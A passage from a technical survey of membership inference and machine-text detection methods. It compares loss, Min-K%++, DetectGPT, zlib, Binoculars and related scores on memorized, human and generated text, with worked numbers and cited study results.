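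*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this by removing sequences from the training data and retraining the models. Even after a strict filter for overlapping text, the models completed some sequences word for word, including the alphabet from K onward, a run of weekdays and dates in December, "Part 5 — Part 6 — Part 7", and the list of US presidents with their terms of office. Unlike the other sequences, the list of presidents can't be worked out from a pattern, so the model must have learned that Thomas Jefferson followed John Adams from text that remained after filtering.

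That ambiguity is behind a disagreement about what such results mean. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) object that near copies of a deleted text may remain in the training data, in which case the model has still seen its content. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, many of the memorized sequences it found were software licenses and other boilerplate, and it removed only verbatim occurrences of them. The objection is reasonable for this kind of text because licenses exist in many slightly different versions, so removing exact matches could leave near copies.

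Cooper and colleagues accept that a model's ability to output a text proves little by itself about whether the model memorized it. One published method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method counts Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" as memorized. Cooper and colleagues got the same result for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after that model was trained.

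Their remedy is to run the same procedure on comparable text that the model can't have seen, and to claim memorization only for passages that score higher than that text. They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the model's cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so around a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary guessing. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and close to zero for new ones, and the only match among the new passages turned out to be older text.

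The members in this comparison are also older than the non-members, so the criticism of WikiMIA applies in principle. If articles about recent events are harder to guess, guessing accounts for more than a quarter of the 10-token matches. The date gap matters less for 50-token endings, because a model will rarely guess that much ordinary prose word for word, whatever its date.

### Contamination tests

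Endings are often short in practice, because people use completion to check whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, and many questions are short. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often this check goes wrong. Anand gave seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, and compared their continuations with the real endings. The controls were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

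The test can require either an exact match or a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording agrees in the same order. Using ROUGE-L, with 60% of each problem as the prompt, the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. For models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the rate fell to zero on the long endings. Depending on the model, between half and three quarters of all flags came from the short endings.

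On the AIME problems, exact matching produced no false positives when the prompt contained 40% or 60% of the text. With 80% of the text in the prompt, it flagged 8.6% of the cases overall and 6.2% of those from the 2026 problems. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n," which may be all that is left to complete at 80%.

Stock phrases accounted for fewer of the flags than Anand had predicted. He checked whether a continuation matched the endings of other problems of similar length as well as it matched its own problem's ending, and this explained only 21% of the flags on MATH-500. More often, the beginning of a problem determines its ending, for instance because the last words repeat a quantity defined earlier.

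A useful control is therefore to give the same problems to models from other families. Anand kept only the flags on problems where the other families' median score was below 0.5. With 60% prompts, this reduced the share of MATH-500 flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the share for every model outside its family to 1.6% or less. The Qwen2.5 signal stayed about the same size at all three prompt lengths, as expected if that model had seen some of the problems. If all the families had trained on a problem, though, this control would wrongly remove its flags.

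The test can also miss contamination. Earlier work found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. After DeepSeek trained that model further, the resulting model completed 2.6%. Anand suspects that such a model may keep the benefit of having seen the problems but lose the ability to recite them, although he didn't test that directly. His control set is also small, so the false positive rates for individual models are rough estimates.

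### Where the trace is strong

Two books in a model's training data can leave very different traces. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors, and scored every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. They set the threshold for each older book at the highest score of any passage in its newer counterpart, after removing quotations from earlier works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

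The bars lay between 10^-27 and 10^-21, which over 50 tokens corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.5 to 2.6. Passages above the bar covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. In *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, only one passage cleared the bar. The study doesn't establish why, but the most likely reason is that the two bestsellers appear in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, and *Killer Instinct* doesn't. Most of the text above the bar was still far from extractable. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

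The threshold comes from human prose, so it can show that a passage is more predictable than the author's other writing, but it can't rule out that a model wrote the passage, because models also produce text with a perplexity below 3. A document that the model saw once has about the same loss as it would have had without training on it, so it is likely to pass for generated text only if it is unusually predictable. Heavy repetition in the training data lowers the loss on ordinary human prose into the range of generated text, where a low loss is least useful for telling the two apart.

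## What membership tests do with machine-generated text

In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) found that most of the membership tests they checked rated machine-generated text as more likely to be training data than the actual training data. Generated text can therefore mislead evaluations that use it to make up for the shortage of known non-members. It would otherwise suit this purpose, because a passage that a model writes today can't have been in last year's training data, and researchers can produce as many passages as they like on the same subjects as the members, without the date gap that spoiled WikiMIA.

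Their target was GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile. The human texts were Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers from MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the training and held-out parts of the Pile. To make generated non-members, they gave each of five models, including GPT-Neo itself, the first 30 tokens of each human non-member and let it continue for up to 200 tokens. They used the same members throughout, so any change in the AUC comes from the non-members.

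Besides the plain loss, the tests included two that look only at a text's least likely tokens. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the lowest K% of tokens, often the lowest 20%, on the theory that a text from the training data contains few tokens that the model rates as very unlikely. Min-K%++ does the same after standardizing each token's log-probability against the model's predictions for that position. The table gives the AUCs:

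| Source of the non-members | Wikipedia, loss | Wikipedia, Min-K% | Wikipedia, Min-K%++ | arXiv, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | about 0.79 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (the target) | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.326 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.457 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.324 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 |

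On Wikipedia, the loss test ranks a real training article above a GPT-Neo continuation only 24 times in 100, and Min-K%++ does so about 2 times in 100. On arXiv, the rates for the two Min-K tests range from 3.4 to 53.4 in 100.

The Min-K tests probably do worse because they score only the least likely 20% of tokens (40 in a text of 200), where human and generated writing differ most. People regularly choose words to which a model assigns very low probability, including in texts that the model trained on once. A generator samples such words less often, especially at a low temperature.

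Text from a model other than the target can also mislead the tests. On the loss test, Llama 3.1's continuations looked even more like GPT-Neo's training data than GPT-Neo's own continuations did, although both Min-K tests gave the opposite order. Text from Llama 2, which is about the same size as Llama 3.1, misled the tests much less. Sampling settings may explain some of these differences.

The human baseline of 0.657 is probably too high. Naseh and Mireshghallah used subsets of MIMIR that limit the overlap in wording between members and non-members, and Duan and colleagues found that limiting this overlap by itself raises the loss test's AUC. With an ordinary random sample of held-out articles, the baseline would be closer to 0.5. The fall to 0.238 would then be smaller, but the test would still rank texts in the wrong order just as often.

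### A criterion for remedies

None of the non-members in this experiment, human or generated, were in the training data, except for the occasional continuation that copies a training text. A test that responded only to membership would therefore rank members above generated text as often as it ranks them above human text. So the AUC of a proposed remedy should stay at the human baseline when generated text replaces the human non-members.

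An AUC can fall short of this and still be above 0.5. On arXiv, the loss test scored 0.694 against text by Llama 2. That would look moderately good for a membership test, but the test has lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Against text by GPT-3.5, it has lost about three fifths.

An AUC far above the baseline is also a failure. The test is scoring generated text as less like training data than unseen human text, so its scores must depend on machine authorship or something that goes with it, such as length. Such a test would perform very well in an evaluation with generated non-members and worse with human-written ones. The zlib test, which divides the loss by the text's compressed size, fails in this way, though Naseh and Mireshghallah count its high AUCs as robustness. Comparison with a reference model fails in both directions, with some AUCs too high and others too low.

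Meeting the criterion isn't enough. A test that outputs random numbers has an AUC of 0.5 with both kinds of non-members, so the AUC with human non-members also has to be clearly above 0.5. The two AUCs could also agree by accident if some generated texts score too high and others too low. A more direct check is to rank the human non-members against the generated ones, which should give an AUC of 0.5.

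The criterion conflicts with the theorem that links the two tasks. The likelihood ratio that best identifies members among human texts also tends to be high for generated text, so the best membership test in the usual sense would fail here by mistaking generated text for members. A better membership test therefore won't necessarily solve the problem, and a remedy needs information besides the ratio.

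### Measuring the effect of machine authorship and removing it

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, try to correct for the difference between generated and human text. They work on dataset inference, which aims to determine whether a model trained on a whole collection, such as one author's blog. The method combines several membership scores for many passages, then tests whether the suspect collection scores differently from a comparable collection that the model has never seen.

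Authors rarely have a suitable unseen collection. Zhao and colleagues tested the most favorable case they could think of, 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled and split at random. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of the posts and applied the standard method to other posts. In all five versions of the experiment, the method wrongly flagged those other posts as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so even a random split left a slight difference between the two sets.

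They therefore generated the unseen collection. GPT-4 paraphrases were unsuitable because a small classifier that saw only the text could tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. They got better results by cutting the author's writing into snippets of at most 64 tokens, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on some of them, and having it complete the others. The author's real endings form the suspect set and the generated endings form the unseen set. The same kind of classifier could barely tell these apart, with an AUC of 0.522.

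That small difference was enough to produce false accusations. The generated endings tended to have lower perplexity than the real ones, which should make the author's text look less like training data. But the standard method fits its weights to whatever separates the two sets, so it can give a perplexity score a negative weight and count the higher perplexity of the author's text as evidence that the model trained on it. Without a correction, the method reported membership with p-values below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the text.

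The correction trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the target model's membership scores. If the model never trained on the author's writing, those scores should add no information beyond the text. The method therefore reports membership only if the second classifier does significantly better than the first. It also forces the weights on the membership scores to be positive.

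On the blog, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 for posts in the training data (p = 0.01) and from 0.538 to 0.539 for the other posts (p = 0.13). Zhao and colleagues also tested Pythia 1B on sixteen parts of the Pile. With a p-value cutoff of 0.05, the method correctly classified the member and non-member sets of every part, although four of the non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09.

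These are good results, but they depend on the text classifier finding every difference that the target model's scores could reveal. A small classifier might miss a difference that a large model's perplexity reflects, and the scores would then help even if the model had never seen the text. Positive weights guard against the most likely case, in which the generated text has the lower perplexity, but they can't make up for a poor generator. With GPT-4's paraphrases, the corrected method failed to detect even the collections that the model had trained on. The method also needs about a thousand passages, so it can't determine where a single text came from.

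### How well methods transfer between the two tasks

If membership tests react to machine authorship, they should also work as detectors of machine-generated text, and detectors should work as membership tests. Koike and colleagues tested this by running 15 methods on both tasks. For membership, they used MIMIR and five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For detection, they used RAID, a benchmark of human and generated text in eight genres. They took the generated text from three open models and scored each text with the model that had produced it.

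They then ranked the methods by average AUC on each task. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the ten methods that did best on membership, it was 0.78. Binoculars, the detector by Hans and colleagues, came first on both tasks. It divides a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model.

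Some of the agreement arises because researchers developed nearly the same method for both tasks. The Neighborhood attack, a membership test, and DetectGPT, a detector, both compare a text's likelihood with that of slightly altered versions, and their results in the experiment are identical.

But the methods were far better at detection than at membership. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, their average membership AUCs ranged from 0.53 to about 0.58. Binoculars reached 0.606 on Wikipedia articles, but as a detector it scored at least 0.995 on abstracts, books, news and poetry from all three generators. Because the membership results are so close together, the methods' ranking may be partly due to chance, and the correlation is less precise than it looks.

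A better membership test can be worse at telling members from generated text. On the same Pythia model, Min-K%++ averaged a membership AUC of 0.574, compared with 0.551 for the loss test. But in Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment, Min-K%++ ranked generated text above real members even more often than the loss test did.

Text from another model isn't always easy to predict. Koike and colleagues also scored text by ChatGPT and GPT-4 with a Llama 3 model of about three billion parameters. Low loss identified ChatGPT's scientific abstracts with an AUC of 0.96 and GPT-4's recipes with an AUC of 0.934. For GPT-4's abstracts, the AUC was 0.385, so these were usually less predictable than the human ones. The human abstracts may have been unusually easy for Llama to predict, either because they are formulaic or because it had trained on some of them. Either way, the results with GPT-Neo don't apply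 to every combination of generator, scoring model and genre.

### Ordinary training text is easier to separate

Min-K%++ fails as a membership test when it compares GPT-Neo's training articles with the model's own output. Its AUC is 0.024, which means it almost always ranks the generated text as more likely to be training data. Reversing the ranking therefore separates the two almost perfectly, which seems to contradict the idea that likelihood can't tell familiar text from generated text.

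*Telescope* (Nassif and Cooper, 2026) provides a more direct example using SmolLM-360M, a small open model whose training data included both FineWeb, a collection of human-written web text, and Cosmopedia V2, a collection of model-generated text. Both kinds of text were therefore members. Perplexity still separated the two collections with an AUC of 0.952, so training on the human text had not made it as predictable as the generated text. Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.769, and a new score called Telescope Perplexity reached 0.996.

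Telescope Perplexity measures how unlikely the model thinks it is that each token will immediately occur again. For a text of L tokens:

Telescope Perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i comes next | all tokens up to and including token i)

In the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", ordinary perplexity uses the probability of "began" after "The kettle", while Telescope Perplexity uses the probability of a second "kettle" there. A typical repeat probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a score of 6.9, and 1 in 5,000 gives 8.5. A higher score is evidence of machine authorship, which is the reverse of ordinary perplexity.

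Nassif and Cooper's explanation is that language models learn a strong aversion to repeating tokens early in training and never lose it. In their view, generated text triggers this "vestigial heuristic" more strongly than human text does. As evidence, they show that the score rises sharply over the early training checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B and then levels off.

The signal is also fairly local. When each prediction could use only the most recent token as context, Telescope Perplexity's AUC on a set of human and ChatGPT answers fell from 0.995 to 0.897, and ordinary perplexity's fell from 0.991 to 0.761. Sun and Cai's regression on GPT-4o's text similarly had an AUC of 0.988 using only scores from shortened contexts and 0.937 using only scores from the full context. A model can't recall a particular document from one token of context, so much of the difference between human and generated text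 must come from general habits of word choice.

Nassif and Cooper conclude that the signal comes from learned biases, not memorized data. Their experiment shows that being in the training data doesn't erase the difference between human and generated text, but it is less clear how much of the 0.952 is due to authorship. One collection came from the web and a model wrote the other on request, so the two presumably also differ in subject and style.

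A rough calculation shows why a single exposure doesn't close the gap. If the losses of each group of texts follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.952 puts the average losses of the human and generated collections about 2.4 standard deviations apart. For GPT-Neo's own continuations and its Wikipedia training articles, the gap is about 1.0. Duan and colleagues' AUC of 0.516 for training articles against ordinary held-out ones corresponds to a gap of only 0.06. These figures come from different models and texts, so the comparison is loose, but ordinary training exposure clearly has a far smaller effect than machine authorship.

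Memorized text is different because heavy repetition can close the likelihood gap. The separation between SmolLM's two training collections is an average over many documents, few of which are likely to be memorized, so it is weak evidence about memorized text.

Telescope Perplexity probably has the same weakness. If a model gives 99.9% of the probability to the true next token of a memorized text, a repeat of the current token can get at most 0.1%, unless the true next token is that repeat. The surprisal of the repeat is then at least 6.9, however much probability the model usually gives to repetition. This follows from the formula and has not been measured here, though Nassif and Cooper do list formulaic and stylized genres, such as poetry and some news, as a limitation. On news articles written by ChatGPT, Telescope Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.905 over twelve scoring models, compared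 with 0.988 for ordinary perplexity.

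## Corrections that use the expected surprise or the text itself

Practical tests differ mainly in what they substitute for P_Q(x), a text's unknown probability in human writing. Koike and colleagues group most of the substitutes by whether they come from an outside distribution, such as a second model or a compression program, or from altered versions of the text.

### Surprisal and entropy

The cheapest baseline is the entropy of the model's own predictions, which takes no extra computation. If a program samples the next token at temperature 1, token v comes up with probability p(v) and has a surprisal of −log p(v). The average surprisal is therefore

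Σ p(v) × (−log p(v))

which is the definition of entropy. Over a long text sampled this way, average surprisal and average entropy are nearly equal, whether the text is a list of numbers or a surreal poem. At a lower temperature, the average surprisal falls below the entropy. In the textbook's four-word example, it was 1.02 at a temperature of 0.5, against an entropy of 1.21.

Human text can also have an average surprisal equal to the average entropy of the model's predictions. This happens when no change of temperature would improve the model's predictions on that text, which follows from setting the derivative of the loss with respect to 1/τ to zero. So on the kind of human text that a model predicts well, comparing surprisal with entropy mostly detects low-temperature sampling, and text that the model wrote at temperature 1 should score about the same as human text.

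For memorized text, surprisal and entropy can both be close to zero, so it matters a lot whether one subtracts or divides them. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a passage a probability of 0.99 and gives the remaining 0.01 to a single alternative. The average surprisal is 0.010 and the average entropy is 0.056. The difference is negligible, but the ratio is 0.18, far below the value of about 1 for ordinary human text.

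One wrong word can also change the ratio sharply. If someone's copy of the passage has a wrong word that the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total surprisal rises from 2.0 to 11.2. This is about equal to the total entropy, so the ratio rises to 1.0. In an ordinary passage with an average surprisal of 2.0 and an average entropy of 2.5, the same word would raise the ratio only from 0.80 to 0.81.

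### Min-K%++ and Fast-DetectGPT

Min-K%++, the membership test that did worst against generated text in Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment, scores each token by its distance from the entropy:

token score = (log p(actual token) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the next token's log-probability, with each possible token weighted by its probability. Since μ is the negative of the entropy, the numerator is the entropy minus the surprisal. A text's score is the average over its lowest-scoring K% of tokens.

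*Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) motivates its score with the example of a token that has a probability of 0.2 in two situations. In the first, it is the most likely of ten possible tokens, while in the second, another token is much more likely. A test that uses only the token's probability can't distinguish the two. If the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally in the first situation, the Min-K%++ score is 2.0. If one rival has 0.7 in the second situation and the other eight share 0.1 equally, the score is −0.5. Zhang and colleagues take the high score as a sign of training data because they expect training to make each training text a local maximum, more probable than its close neighbors. They support this with a mathematical argument about continuous data and a demonstration on an image model, where changing single pixels of a training image made it less likely.

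The correction partly accounts for the difficulty of the text, and on the date-split WikiMIA dataset it raised the AUC by 6 to 10 percentage points over Min-K%. On data without the date gap, the gain is small. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports AUCs on Wikipedia articles of 0.495 to 0.603 for Min-K%++ and 0.501 to 0.575 for Min-K%, depending on the target model.

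Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, use the same comparison to detect generated text. They add up the log-probabilities over the whole text before standardizing:

score = (log p(x) − total of the μ's) / √(total of the σ²'s)

When one model does all the scoring, the numerator is the total entropy minus the total surprisal. Averaged over three datasets and five generators, entropy alone had an AUC of 0.505 and likelihood alone had 0.868, while the combination had 0.989. Entropy by itself is almost useless for telling who wrote a text, but it improves the likelihood score because it gives the surprisal to expect.

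Bao and colleagues report that human text typically scores close to 0 and generated text around 3. Plain sampling at temperature 1 can't explain the 3, because the numerator would average zero. If the surprisal of each token has a standard deviation of 2, a score of 3 on a 200-token text means that its average surprisal is about 0.42 below the entropy. A lower temperature would lower the average surprisal in this way, and so would common samplers that skip the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p.

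A simple case gives an idea of how the two scores treat memorized text. Suppose that every token in a text has the same probability p, and that the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens. The Min-K%++ score is then √((1−p)/p), regardless of vocabulary size, and the Fast-DetectGPT score is this multiplied by the square root of the text's length.

| Probability of each token | Perplexity | Min-K%++ | Fast-DetectGPT, 200 tokens |
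|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 14.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

Both scores fall as the model's predictions become more certain. A moderately well memorized text gets a Fast-DetectGPT score in or beyond the machine range, but a perfectly memorized text scores nearly the same as ordinary human writing. A detector of this kind might therefore flag less thoroughly memorized texts and clear the most thoroughly memorized ones. Real predictions are less regular than those in this calculation, and one odd word would change the result, but the calculation shows that a higher score doesn't always mean stronger memorization.

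For membership inference, the trend favors generated text. The most likely token always scores at least zero, so text from greedy decoding has no negative scores and can easily outscore a memorized text whose tokens all score near zero. Ordinary human text contains tokens with strongly negative scores, which helps explain the test's AUC of 0.024 against GPT-Neo's continuations.

### Altered copies of the text

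Another way to estimate how likely a text should be is to change a few words and score the result. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, do this in three steps:

1. Hide random two-word spans until 15% of the words are hidden, and let T5, a model trained to fill gaps, replace them. Repeat this to get about 100 altered copies.
2. Compute the log-probability of the original and of each copy under the model that may have written the text.
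3. Subtract the average of the copies from the original. A large drop is evidence that the model wrote the text.

The score is log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)], where x̃ is an altered copy of the text x. Dividing it by the standard deviation of log p(x̃) over the copies works slightly better. The score approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the text. Generated text tends to be near a peak, so almost any rewording makes it less likely, whereas rewording human text can make it more or less likely.

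On news articles, the method raised the average AUC over five generators from 0.83 for likelihood alone to 0.97. It had less room to improve on stories, where likelihood alone already reached 0.95. Mitchell and colleagues generated these texts by sampling at temperature 1. When they used top-p sampling instead, the AUC for likelihood alone on news rose to 0.92.

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023), Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues use almost the same formula to find training data. Their neighborhood attack subtracts the average loss of about 100 altered copies from the loss of the original text. Each copy replaces one word with a substitute that BERT, another gap-filling model, scores highly. They argue that a plausible alternative wording should be about as likely as the original, and that a much lower loss for the original "could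 therefore only be a result of overfitting".

DetectGPT is a counterexample to that "only", because the same drop appears when the model wrote the text and never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat local maxima as evidence of training. These signals are reasonable evidence of training if one already knows that a person wrote the text, and of model authorship if one already knows that the model didn't train on it.

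Mattern and colleagues couldn't have found this problem in their experiments, because people wrote all the texts they tested. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on half of each dataset (the members) and used the other half as non-members. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack identified 8.3% of members among news summaries, compared with 3.5% for the loss alone. On Wikipedia it identified 2.3%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

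Altered copies correct for difficult subjects, since every copy is on the same subject, but they don't correct for memorization and may even amplify its effect. Changing a word in generated prose might raise that word's surprisal from 1.5 to 3.5. In a memorized passage, the expected word has a surprisal near zero and any substitute might have 9. Because this increase is much larger, DetectGPT would score the memorized passage as more likely to be generated than text that actually is. The same would happen with a list that counts upward, whoever wrote it. Text that exists in many slightly different versions, such as a software license, is an exception because the training data may contain some of the altered copies.

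### Compressed length

The zlib test divides a model's perplexity on a text, or the logarithm of that perplexity, by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. The test comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which generated many samples from a language model and looked for those copied from its training data.

Zlib shortens a text mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. A page that repeats one sentence therefore has a very small compressed size, and dividing by that size cancels the page's low perplexity. A memorized paragraph of normal prose compresses no better than any other paragraph, so its score stays low after the division. The correction thus removes repetitive text, which is one kind of predictable text.

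This makes the ratio useful for finding memorized passages among a model's other output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found it precise enough to do so. At the lowest threshold, a manual web search confirmed that more than 30% of the passages were copies, and 15% occurred word for word in the study's own comparison data. Kandpal and colleagues' results for heavily duplicated passages are consistent with this.

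The gain depends on the task. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used the ratio to choose the correct ending of a training passage from several candidates, and also tried multiplying perplexity by compressed size instead of dividing. Both methods improved the results only marginally. Since multiplying and dividing had similar effects, compressed size can't be contributing much here.

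The results are very different when the memorized texts are ordinary training articles. In Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment, the zlib test's AUC was 0.623 on Wikipedia and 0.718 on arXiv when the non-members were written by humans. It rose to 0.958 and 0.996 when the non-members were continuations by Llama 2. The AUC was higher than with human non-members for all five generators on both datasets, though only 0.650 for GPT-3.5 on Wikipedia. Naseh and Mireshghallah leave the reason open.

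Koike and colleagues supply the likely one. They found that machine-written text compresses better than human text, and a smaller compressed size raises the ratio, which the test reads as evidence against membership. Here is an invented example:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Compressed size | Ratio × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human article in the training data | 2.6 | 450 bytes | 5.8 |
| Generated continuation | 2.3 | 360 bytes | 6.4 |

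The continuation has lower perplexity, but the test ranks the article as more likely to be training data, only because the article compresses less well.

The effect on the ratio depends on whether loss or compressed size falls more in generated text. In Koike and colleagues' data, the two fell by similar proportions, so the ratio stayed about the same and the zlib test ranked 14th of 15 methods at detecting generated text. Llama 2's continuations had the highest loss of the five generators under GPT-Neo, so the fall in loss offset less of the fall in compressed size.

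Length may also have contributed. Perplexity is an average per token, while the compressed size covers the whole text, so halving a text's length roughly doubles the ratio. The continuations had at most 200 tokens. If they tended to be shorter than the training articles, the difference in length explains part of the 0.958.

### Binoculars

Entropy is a less reliable baseline when the prompt is missing. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "capybara" is predictable given that request, but a detector receives only the answer. The answer's log-perplexity under Falcon was 2.20, above the average for human text, and DetectGPT classified it as human.

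Their method, Binoculars, divides the log-perplexity by a baseline from two related models, here called A and B:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ over positions Σ over tokens v of p_A(v) × log p_B(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity under B / log cross-perplexity

In the standard version, A is Falcon-7B and B is Falcon-7B-Instruct, the same model further trained to follow instructions. The cross-perplexity estimates B's average surprise if each next token were sampled from A at temperature 1. It equals the entropy of A plus a penalty for differences between the two models' predictions. Text about a capybara doing astrophysics is hard for both models to predict, so the cross-perplexity rises along with the perplexity. The GPT-4 answer scored 0.73, well below the cutoff of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labeled it as machine-written.

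The limit at temperature 1 applies here too. A text that Falcon-7B sampled at temperature 1 would score about 1, and Hans and colleagues report that human text also averages about 1 (random tokens average 1.35). The method therefore works because most generated text is more predictable than text sampled at temperature 1.

To see what Binoculars does with memorized text, Hans and colleagues tried eleven well-known texts:

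| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.668 | 0.879 | 0.760 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.000 | 1.234 | 0.810 | machine |
| *Cosmos* series, snippet | 2.391 | 2.828 | 0.845 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.117 | 1.219 | 0.917 | human |
| Oscar Wilde quotation | 2.922 | 3.078 | 0.949 | human |
| *White Night*, snippet | 2.688 | 2.813 | 0.956 | human |
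| "Wish You Were Here" | 2.500 | 2.594 | 0.964 | human |
| *Harry Potter*, snippet | 2.594 | 2.688 | 0.965 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.719 | 2.750 | 0.989 | human |
| *Crime and Punishment*, snippet | 2.875 | 2.906 | 0.989 | human |
| "To Fall In Love With You" | 3.297 | 3.266 | 1.010 | human |

Binoculars flagged three of the eleven texts as machine-written: the Constitution, the "I have a dream" speech and the *Cosmos* snippet. A cutoff on log-perplexity alone that flagged three texts would have flagged "Blowin' in the Wind" instead of *Cosmos*, so the correction replaced one false positive with another. The song's log-perplexity is close to the speech's, but its expected surprisal under the two models was also low, perhaps because of the refrain, and its ratio of 1.117/1.219 is just above the cutoff. The *Cosmos* snippet's log-perplexity is more than twice the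 song's, but its expected surprisal was even higher, so its ratio fell below the cutoff.

Both quantities are well above zero for all of these texts. Even the Constitution had a perplexity of nearly 2. Its ratio is low because its actual surprisal is about a quarter less than the baseline, and low-temperature sampling has the same effect.

Hans and colleagues defend the result. They say Binoculars predicts how likely a similar language model could have generated the text, and a model could well generate the Constitution. They think flagging memorized text may be fine or even desirable when checking for plagiarism, but undesirable when removing machine-written text from a training corpus.

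This correctly describes what the score measures. In the ideal case, where a model's output has the same distribution as its training data, no test could do better. But the paper also defines a false positive as human text labeled as machine-generated, and it uses that definition to measure the method's accuracy. By that definition, flagging the Constitution is an error. The plagiarism example is also weaker than it sounds. A student who hands in a famous speech has copied it, but the flag wrongly labels it as machine-generated, and a student who quotes the speech at length with proper credit would get the same flag.

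### Moving the cutoff

Hans and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.901 because it gave the highest accuracy on collections that were half human-written and half machine-written. Someone more worried about false accusations can pick a lower, stricter cutoff.

Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, set their Binoculars cutoff using only human text. They scored 3,000 human documents from eight genres and chose the cutoff that would flag 0.1% of them, which was near 0.80 with the same pair of Falcon models. Binoculars then wrongly flagged 7 of 7,521 other human documents, close to the 0.1% target. It caught 41.3% of the generated documents, many of which had been altered to escape detection.

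With a cutoff of 0.80, the *Cosmos* snippet and the speech would pass, the speech only narrowly, but the Constitution would be flagged. Clearing the Constitution would take a cutoff below 0.76, which would miss a typical generated document, since these averaged about 0.80 before any alteration. Memorized and generated text both score lower than ordinary human text, and a cutoff can only separate low scores from high ones. Flagging only a middle band of scores wouldn't help either, because the Constitution's score falls between the GPT-4 answer's 0.73 and the generated documents' average of 0.80.

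Calibration on human text can also hide the problem, because a detector can meet its target for false positives while flagging every memorized text. If 1 in 2,000 human documents is a memorized text, flagging all of them adds only 0.05 percentage points to the false positive rate, which is half of a 0.1% limit.

Even with a calibrated cutoff, a score may not remain useful with newer models. When Cui and colleagues replaced the Falcon pair with two versions of Gemma-4-12B and recalibrated, Binoculars again flagged very few human documents, but it caught only 0.7% of the generated ones.

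### Changing the score instead

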